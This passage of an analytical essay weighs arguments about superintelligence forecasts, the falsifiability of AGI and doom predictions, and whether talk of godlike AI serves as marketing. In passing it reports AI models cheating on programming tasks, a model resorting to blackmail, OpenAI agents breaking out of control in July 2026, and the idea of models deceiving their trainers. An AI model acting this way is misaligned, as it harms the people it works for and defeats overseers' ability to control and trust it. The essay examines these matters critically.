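| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% |

In the 60 percent case, the person multiplies odds of 1 to 1 by 60/90 and gets 2 to 3, or a belief of 40 percent. In the 10 percent case, the odds fall to 1 to 9, or 10 percent. If the talk is equally likely either way, as in the bottom row, hearing it doesn't change the person's belief. So even if the scholars' descriptions are accurate, they give a sceptic no case unless religious talk is much less likely about a real superintelligence than about an imaginary one.

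A long list of resemblances can make the argument look stronger than it is, because the resemblances usually come together. People who expect the end of the world tend to follow somebody who announced it and to think that some will be saved, so after the first resemblance the others add little. Someone who treated the apocalypse, salvation, immortality, the prophets and the elect as five separate clues, and multiplied by 60/90 for each, would end at about 12 percent, which is too low.

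Technical evidence can also outweigh the religious talk. Suppose the same person learns of evidence that would be ten times as likely if superintelligence were coming as if it were not. A 40 percent belief that it is coming would rise to about 87 percent, and a 10 percent belief to about 53 percent. The disagreement about religious talk would still matter, but less than one about whether the technical evidence is that strong.

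The dispute therefore depends on whether a real technology of this power would attract religious talk anyway. History suggests that it would. Five months before Miller's followers waited for Christ, Samuel Morse opened the telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore with a line from the Bible, "What hath God wrought". Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic test Trinity. According to Aupers, hackers and technology journalists in the 1990s celebrated the internet as a substitute for heaven. All three technologies worked. A machine that surpassed people at every mental task would be stranger than any of them, and it is hard to imagine everyone discussing it in purely practical terms. A 10 percent chance of religious talk about a real superintelligence therefore looks much too low. Something close to 90 percent seems more reasonable, which makes the discount small.

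The internet also shows that religious talk about a technology is better evidence against promises of eternal life than against the technology's importance. Anyone who dismissed the internet in 1995 because its admirers talked like mystics would have been right to doubt eternal life online but badly wrong about its importance. The four routes to immortality that Cegłowski lists deserve more suspicion than the forecast that AI will outperform scientists, since people have always wanted to live for ever and have concluded that they will from very different starting points.

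Cegłowski gives the best example himself near the end of his talk, when he imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook to Isaac Newton, who was an alchemist as well as a physicist. Newton would first look for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold, and would find that his successors could make gold, though it was radioactive. He would also read that every star turns some elements into others, and that two handfuls of a new metal could blow up a city. Cegłowski says it would be hard to explain this without sounding mystical. A contemporary of Newton's who dismissed all of alchemy as mysticism would have been wrong to rule out making gold, though right to reject the alchemists' hope that the stone would make them immortal.

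## The argument that predictions about superintelligence cannot be proved wrong

William Miller named a day for Christ's return, and on 23 October 1844 everybody could see that he had been wrong. Some critics say that believers in superintelligence never run that risk, either because their claims are too vague for any event to contradict or because they postpone the date whenever it comes near. These two complaints conflict, because if a prediction has already failed several times, events can contradict it.

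### Untestable claims and moving dates

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because somebody might find a black swan. The prediction that superintelligence will arrive one day is not falsifiable, because however long people wait, it might still arrive later. The claim that AI will never surpass people is falsifiable, since a single machine could refute it, but no amount of waiting could confirm it.

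Believers can make their claim testable by adding a definition and a deadline. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but described the AI loosely. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines powerful AI precisely enough that the prediction could be proved wrong, and gives the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The researcher gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wishes it had also said what people should expect to see before then.

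Moving a deadline is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen by March, then in February changes the date to May. If the builder has found rot under the floor, May is a better estimate than March was. But if the builder says "two more months" every month without giving a reason, the customer should stop trusting the estimates. It helps to ask whether the remaining wait ever gets shorter, and whether new evidence ever moves the date earlier.

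Forecasts in percentages are harder to prove wrong, because neither outcome refutes someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance. The outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. In late November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, he would have made the explosion 2.5 times as likely as Erdil did (50/20), while Erdil would have made its absence 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo did (80/50). Whatever happens by 2029 will therefore be modest evidence about which of them is the better forecaster, and people will need several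 such outcomes to be sure.

Forecasts of extinction are the hardest to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity, with an estimate by the London merchant John Graunt. In 1662, he used parish records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat Graunt's sums, but there are no records of past species that built superintelligence. Someone who predicts doom has to defend the figure by testing the steps that would lead to it, such as AI systems developing goals that their makers did not intend.

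### AGI as a conspiracy theory

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, made the broadest version of the complaint in MIT Technology Review. He thinks that a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything is not a technology at all but "a dream, unmoored from reality". He draws several parallels with conspiracy theories:

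- AGI has no fixed meaning, so a critic who argues against one version soon faces another.
- Deadlines pass, and believers set new ones without losing confidence.
- Believers notice the evidence that suits them. When GPT-5 disappointed many of them in August 2025, they put back the date instead of doubting that AGI was attainable.
- Believers feel they have seen a truth that most people cannot see yet.
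- They expect an event that will either rescue everyone or destroy everyone.

Heaven is right that the meaning of AGI shifts, and a believer who won't choose a definition deserves the criticism. His point about GPT-5 is weaker. On 20 August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) described what very fast progress that year might have looked like, with models already completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Models had not reached that level, but the length of task they could complete half the time had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, against a historical average of about 210. Progress had therefore been faster than usual, though without a very large jump. In the same month, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2029.

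Heaven sees this sort of revision as an excuse, but changing the date was a sensible response. A disappointing model is good evidence against AGI in 2026 but only weak evidence against AGI ever arriving, because it is roughly what people should expect both if AGI is impossible and if it is five years away.

Belief in AGI also depends less on claims of secrecy, which make conspiracy theories hard to refute. A conspiracy theorist usually blames events on people plotting in secret, and can treat a lack of evidence as proof of a successful cover-up. The companies trying to build AGI announce that they are doing so, publish test results and use them to raise money. They do keep some research secret, and a believer could appeal to unreleased models whenever the public ones disappoint. That argument would come close to Heaven's description. But most of the believers' case rests on models that anyone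 can try.

### The quarrel over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A month after Heaven's essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a narrower charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published that year by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The three expect AI to become very powerful, and they founded Mechanize, whose long-term aim is to automate all valuable work in the economy. They object to the book's prediction that AI will kill everyone, but not to the idea that it will surpass people.

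Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with strange, unpredictable preferences, much as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. They say a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues reply that this theory ought to predict something about today's models, since companies train them with the same methods. If the theory applies only to machines that do not exist yet, they argue, nobody can test it before it is too late.

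They give an example of how the theory avoids being proved wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. Most people would want specific evidence of a plot before refusing a cookie.

The book's online appendix does offer evidence, including models that cheated on programming tasks, a model that resorted to blackmail, and Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all this behaviour is human rather than alien, since Hitler was human. That is a good answer to the word "alien", but their theory that AI has "human drives" could also explain almost any misconduct after the event, because people have lied, cheated, murdered and tried to conquer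 the world.

They also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every connection in the model directly, so they argue it should give developers much closer control. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this confuses access with control. Developers can change every connection, but they do it through a simple measure of success and a standard rule for adjusting the connections, both of which would easily fit into DNA.

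Several other replies to Barnett and colleagues defended reasoning without experiments. A weak model may be unable to deceive its trainers, so its honesty is little evidence that a model able to deceive them would be honest. One reader argued that if a person can already think of a strategy for deceiving the trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a cleverer machine will find it too. The same reader complained that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. These are fair points about where to look for danger, but they do not justify the book title's near-certainty that the danger is real.

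Another reader thought the dispute about alien preferences was a distraction, because a superintelligence with an ordinary selfish human's preferences would be dangerous enough. A defender of the essay answered that this was a different argument from the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Both were right. The reader's argument is more plausible than the book's, and it survives the objection about Hitler, but it does not make the book's argument more plausible.

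The readers also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky deserved credit for foreseeing how today's models misbehave. One pointed out that researchers had noticed similar failures before he wrote about them. In a 1998 experiment, for example, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

### What would change their minds

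Barnett and colleagues want a theory of hostile superintelligence that correctly predicts how earlier systems behave. They say it would be unreasonable to demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They think Yudkowsky and Soares' theory most naturally predicts that people would often catch today's models plotting to kill everyone, but they think this rarely if ever happens. Frequent plots would presumably count against Barnett and colleagues' view, though they set no threshold. They also accept that risks with precedents in existing systems are plausible. By that standard, the break-in by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 should make them somewhat more worried about agents that evade control, but it would not show that such agents want to kill anyone.

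Yudkowsky said in the forum discussion that he had changed course before. In 2001 he realised that a powerful AI might not be friendly by default and turned his institute towards safety, although its main backer had been paying it to build AI as fast as possible. In the early 2020s he concluded that researchers would not make AI safe in time, and the institute turned to warning the public. These changes are evidence that he can abandon a position, but both made him more worried, and he did not name an observation that would make him less worried.

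Two other readers tried to settle their disagreement with a bet. An ordinary bet doesn't work, because a doomer who won would not be alive to collect, and a believer who expects limitless wealth would not need the winnings. They therefore discussed a bet in which the sceptic would pay the believer $1,000 immediately. If the world was still recognisable at the end of 2034, the believer would pay back $2,000, increased in line with global share prices. Assuming that both pay what they owe, the bet is worth taking for the believer only if they think there is a better than even chance that money will have stopped mattering by then. The discussion made them put a date and a sum of money on their opinions, but they postponed the decision. The sceptic guessed that there was about a 25 percent chance of never seeing the money again.

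### Predictions and their outcomes

Both sides have made many testable predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared a number of forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had reasons to like this result, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he also reported that his own forecasts had underestimated progress.

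The table covers a longer period:

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Believers** | | |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | AI will reach human level by 2029 | Still open |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2027 is the likeliest year for superhuman AI; median dates for AGI are 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2031 (Lifland) | Still open; measured progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario |
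| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Due within months |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 | Still open |
| **Sceptics and slower forecasters** | | |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997 | A computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | Wrong: AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: chatbots could answer such questions within two years |
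| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, March 2022 | Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about progress; right that models would go on making things up |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI will solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 (median) | Wrong by 28 years |
| Many commentators, August 2025 | GPT-5 shows that progress is slowing | Wrong on METR's time horizons, which have since grown faster |

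People remember striking failures, so a table like this cannot show how often either side is right. But believers made most of the older mistakes, and sceptics most of the recent ones. Someone who learned from Simon's generation to distrust promises about AI was right for decades, but stayed distrustful after AI had started to do what was promised. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted much of what AI has since done in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

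Sceptics have done better on the economy. Todd reports that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment. Someone who believed in 2025 that AI would soon prove famous theorems but leave most offices much as they were would have been right on both counts.

Kurzweil is a counterexample to the claim that believers always move the date, because he has kept to 2029 for more than 25 years. His consistency does not make him right, but some experts now think 2029 is too late, although many thought it absurdly early in 1999.

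### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have moved their dates repeatedly, so their forecasts offer a better test of the charge. In *AI 2027* (2025), they chose 2027 because it was the *mode* of their forecasts, the single most likely year. The *median* is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the other 80 percent thinly over later years can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI to arrive later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

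In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had delayed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the journalists had compared the old mode with new medians, which made the delay look longer than it was. The complaint is justified, though people who put a year in their title can hardly be surprised when readers take it as their prediction. The group also listed the two men's past medians for AGI:

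| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The critics' best evidence is in these figures. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025, so the expected wait was getting shorter, as it should. Over the next year, the forecast date became more than three years later. In January 2026 he expected a slightly longer wait for AGI than he had three years earlier.

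In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. They had predicted a score of 85 percent on one well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had expected.

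During 2026, by contrast, their dates moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

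They also admitted that their own model had failed, which shows that it could be proved wrong. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given under a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. Unlike the builder in the example, who only ever asked for more time, these forecasters have moved their dates in both directions and explained why. But their forecasts are too imprecise to be a good guide to what will happen in any particular year, since the dates moved back by three years in one year and forward by about as much in the next.

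### Patel's change of mind

Patel changed his mind at about the same time, after a year and a half of arguing that AI models lack a basic ability to learn on the job. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included AI's progress on problems with checkable answers and METR's finding that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic.

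Patel had defended the slower view in public and had to admit to a large audience that he no longer held it. That makes his change of mind more informative than another statement from someone who always expected superintelligence soon. But it is not independent of the change at the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that many people revised their forecasts in response to the same METR report, including Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI safety. If METR was wrong, all of these revised forecasts may be wrong too, so each revision is not a separate piece of evidence for a reader who already knows about the report.

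A commenter called Jim asked whether Patel had a "real job" in which he used AI every day, because Jim did and was seeing nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he did use it every day, and agreed that it would be naive to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. Jim's experience is good evidence about what AI can do in his job, but weaker evidence about what it can do in AI research, where the models have improved fastest.

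### Moving the goalposts

Believers, in turn, accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. When a machine does something that a sceptic said would require true intelligence, the sceptic decides that the task never required it. Either side can put off being proved wrong indefinitely, since believers can keep choosing later dates for their predictions and sceptics can keep choosing harder tests.

Harder tests, like later dates, are sometimes justified. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it could not hold a conversation. People were right to conclude from this that chess was a poor test of general intelligence. LeCun could similarly argue that a chatbot can describe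 what happens to an object on a moving table without understanding it. But he would then need to name something that a machine could not do without understanding, before a machine does it.

Believers can also make their predictions easier to fulfil by changing the definitions later. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026 could choose an easier definition in December and claim to have been right. Fixing the rules in advance helps prevent this. Kurzweil did so in 2002 when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a Turing test, judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on interviews lasting hours with several judges, so fooling somebody in a casual chat does not count, though many people feel that chatbots passed the test years ago.

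Even careful forecasters find it hard to write rules like these. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer AI was proving dozens of theorems, and she decided the prediction had clearly failed. But when she scored it for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

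Erdil and Kokotajlo ended their debate with predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. People will be able to test the last prediction by timing a robot as it folds laundry.

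## The argument that talk of godlike AI is marketing

Critics suspect that the real purpose of talk about godlike machines is to raise money. If investors believe that a company will build a machine able to do almost everyone's job, they will pay a great deal for a share of that company now, long before anyone can check the prediction. The people who talk most loudly about superintelligence often run or fund the companies that hope to build it, so the critics say listeners should trust them no more than they would trust an advertisement.

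The charge that talk of godlike AI is marketing can mean that people talk this way to raise money, or that the talk raises money whatever their motive. Evidence that the speakers are sincere would count against the first claim but not the second.

### How a promise raises money

*Hype* means promises about a technology that run ahead of the evidence and draw in money, attention or policy. It works as a loop:

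1. A company promises a technology that does not exist yet and would be worth an enormous amount.
2. Investors provide money, and researchers who want to work on the technology take jobs there.
3. Rival companies make similar promises, because they would otherwise lose investors and staff.
4. Journalists, politicians and new investors see the billions being spent and conclude that the promise must be sound, which makes the next round of money easier to raise.

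Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, do not have to think the promise is likely to come true, because they expect a few large successes to cover the losses from many failures. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average the company is worth $100 billion, so the investor could sensibly pay billions for a stake while being 99 percent sure that the promise will fail.

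Vague promises are especially useful for attracting investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with insulin, whose single narrow use makes a failure hard to recover from. A machine that is supposed to do anything can disappoint one group of investors and still attract another. OpenAI's fundraising shows how much money is involved. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to provide up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up.

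The fourth step is poor reasoning if investors are copying one another. When a second investor pays because the first one did, the two investments reflect only one opinion. But the money also buys computer chips, and models trained with more chips have generally performed better, so the loop can help make its own promise come true. O'Sullivan recognises this and objects to it in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay Noema published in December 2025. He thinks the future "narrows to match the prediction" because money and researchers flow to the companies chasing AGI and not to other kinds of AI. This is a serious complaint about who chooses the future, but in making it he concedes that the prediction might come true.

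Ordinary hype usually ends when the product arrives and falls short. Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term *deep hype* for overpromising that can last much longer, because it predicts that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined time, which nobody can verify now. People can also use such a large promise to excuse present harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that because people were not set up to cooperate on climate change, the world should build more data centres and let AI solve the problem.

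Deep hype describes promises with no date well, but some of the promises that Belsunces Gonçalves cites have dates that anyone can check within a few years. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said 2030.

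Todd's comparison of forecasts showed that the companies' recent promises about AI's abilities have only slightly exceeded the evidence. Their promises about the economy fit the definition of hype much better. Altman has written that the price of many goods "will eventually fall dramatically", but AI has not yet had a large effect on total output.

### Why a warning can also sell

Executives who promise that AI will bring abundance sometimes add that it might kill everyone. This warning could work as marketing because the danger shows that the product is powerful. An arms manufacturer might well sell more bombs by warning that one could destroy a city, though a drug company would not sell more pills by warning that they might kill the patient.

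The AI Now Institute finds both a promise and a warning in OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement. The founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much damage it could do. A reader who believes either claim will think the technology immensely important. Warnings also encourage governments to treat AI as a weapon that China must not get first, which gives them a reason to help American companies. The institute compares the result to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws more attention to it.

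O'Sullivan thinks the warnings also give executives authority. If AI could destroy humanity, and only a few companies understand it, their leaders become "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need huge investments and little interference. Altman has also offered a remedy for problems that his own industry may create by co-founding Worldcoin, which presents itself as an identity and financial system for a world full of AI.

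O'Sullivan's main evidence that money comes first is Altman's dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's board removed him over doubts about his candour, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and many employees threatened to leave unless he returned. "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit," O'Sullivan concludes. The episode does suggest that a board with a humanitarian mission could not overrule the company's largest backer. But "never" is too strong, because the directors who dismissed Altman were part of OpenAI too, and some employees may have thought he was the best person to carry out the mission.

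Frightening people is also a risky way to advertise. It can put off customers and bring regulation, which is presumably why tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. It may not even hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public action. Concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The warnings might still impress investors and generals, who want power more than most customers do.

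AI Now also says that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models". It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may be right about AGI, but "shallowness" no longer fairly describes systems that have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the executives write

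Several researchers have looked for the sales pitch in the executives' own words. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's runs to about a thousand words and Amodei's to about ten thousand. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that asks how a writer's choice of words supports somebody's power, and found four moves in both essays:

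- **Disowning the role of prophet, then prophesying.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then imagines AI doubling the human lifespan and curing most mental illness.
- **Making AI seem inevitable.** Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He sums up years of disputed research and investment in three words, "deep learning worked".
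- **Admitting risks without changing course.** Altman says that the story will not be entirely positive, then adds that "the upside is so tremendous" that people must find a way through.
- **Making the company seem necessary without mentioning its business.** Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice.

Competitors usually try to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the resemblance comes partly from their companies' positions. But two people who sincerely expected AI to transform the world might also write similar essays. To tell these explanations apart, Barkett would need to check whether believers with nothing to sell make the same four moves. Barkett considers whether Amodei's caveats are ordinary caution, and answers that real caution would have narrowed the claims that followed. Amodei's essay arguably does narrow them, since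 it lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, examined more people over a longer period. He drew up a list of 19 executives and investors with great influence over AI, found 32 substantial texts by them, and selected 14. These were two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject, published between 2017 and 2025. He then coded individual sentences for signs of excessive trust in technology, such as predictions of utopia, and for signs of the opposite, such as proposals for solutions that do not rely mainly on technology. After adjusting for the length of each text and giving some codes double weight, he calculated two scores:

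adherence = pro − anti

balance = (the smaller of pro and anti) / (pro + anti)

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A balance of one half means the two sides are equal, and zero means the text is completely one-sided.

The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the authors varied widely. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author admitted a risk and then managed it, justified it or explained it away in a way that supported the doctrine. Only Marc Andreessen, in his manifesto, admitted no risks. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, argued for regulation in 2020 and by 2025 was warning against "stymying innovation".

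Barkett found Altman's and Amodei's essays very similar, but Pérez-Urbina found them quite different. Pérez-Urbina scored Altman's *The Intelligence Age* as strongly favourable and one-sided, and treated Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of "Benign Techno-Optimism", which tempers its hopes with real doubts about technology. The two researchers were asking different questions, so both could be right, but their studies give different impressions of Amodei.

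The scoring also counts some worried people as enthusiasts. Admitting a risk earns one point against the doctrine of technological supremacy, while proposing a technical solution earns two points for it. A safety researcher who wrote "AI could escape our control" and then "we need better technical methods of controlling it" would therefore be scored as supporting the doctrine.

Belsunces Gonçalves also read statements and documents by leaders in the field, but without a fixed set of texts or a count. The analysis sorts the uncertainty around AGI into nine areas. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what it would do, when it would arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty in each area leaves room for stories that excite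 or frighten investors. This explains well how people can raise money for something nobody has defined. But Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", which assumes the answer to the question believers and sceptics are arguing about.

Close reading can show how an essay leads its readers from a prediction about AI to the conclusion that a particular company should build it, but, as Barkett acknowledges, it cannot show whether readers are persuaded. It is also weak evidence of what a writer believes, because people choose their words to suit an audience, and Pérez-Urbina warns against treating his scores as measures of anyone's beliefs. It also cannot show whether the predictions are true, and Barkett says the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong. The best evidence that executives were exaggerating to raise money would be private emails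 or testimony showing that they believed something more modest than they said in public.

### Coxon and Hubinger on sincerity

Jacob Coxon's testimony is evidence against the marketing argument. In the seven posts that announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If they were frightening the public to sell a product, they ought to sound calmer in private than in public.

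Coxon also gave up his shares in the company by leaving two months before he would have gained the right to them, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). A person might still do that to become famous, but it would be a strange choice for someone trying to promote the company.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, publicly agreed with him the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it still lacked a plan for aligning a superintelligence with human values, and that it was unclear whether it would find one. It is hard to see why a company that sells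 itself as the safe choice would want a senior employee to say this.

Critics ask why people who believe this keep building. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Amodei accepted much of the criticism. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that he still planned to keep building.

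That position is consistent, because a person can think a race is dangerous and also think that dropping out would leave it to more reckless people. It is also very convenient for the people who hold it, because it gives them a reason to continue the work that pays them. Convenient reasoning deserves extra checking even when it is sincere.

Coxon and Hubinger are good evidence against the claim that nobody in these companies believes the warnings. They cannot speak for every executive, and their example does not answer the claim about the warnings' effects. O'Sullivan suspects that safety teams full of believers give their employers "moral cover", which would work better if the believers were sincere. In posts that had well over 160 million views within days, Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". He was trying to slow the companies down, but an investor might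 have seen the same posts as a reason to invest.

Even a purely commercial motive would not make the predictions false. If an executive would predict superintelligence whether or not it was coming, the prediction is not evidence for or against it, and a listener should judge the question on other grounds.

### Money behind the backlash

Sceptics can have something to sell too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) looked at who attacked AI safety advocates on Twitter in the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation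 unnecessary. All nine surged immediately after Coxon resigned.

Johnston concluded that much of this came from a network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and the industry's political groups. He named Leading the Future, an industry-affiliated political group, and Andreessen's venture capital firm, which helps fund some of the lobbying. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". But Johnston also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

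Johnston also takes a side. He describes the growing concern about AI after the resignation sympathetically, and attributes "less-than-pure motivations" to the industry figures who oppose regulation. His method also makes the backlash look more coordinated than it may have been. He chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his data cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with money at stake. The sudden surge does not prove coordination either, since a post seen by more than a hundred million people would provoke many replies on the same day. He admits that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, but he did not count their posts in the same way.

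If Johnston is right about the money, readers have a reason to look for better sources than the accounts he studied. But neither that money nor Altman's interest in raising funds shows how dangerous or capable AI is.

His findings also count against the theory that warnings of doom are good marketing for the industry, since some of AI's largest investors are paying to discredit those warnings. A defender of the theory could reply that the industry is divided. Strict rules might suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which can afford to comply, and hurt the start-ups that venture capitalists fund. That reply is plausible, but it replaces the claim that warnings of doom sell AI with the narrower claim that they help two companies against their rivals.

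### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

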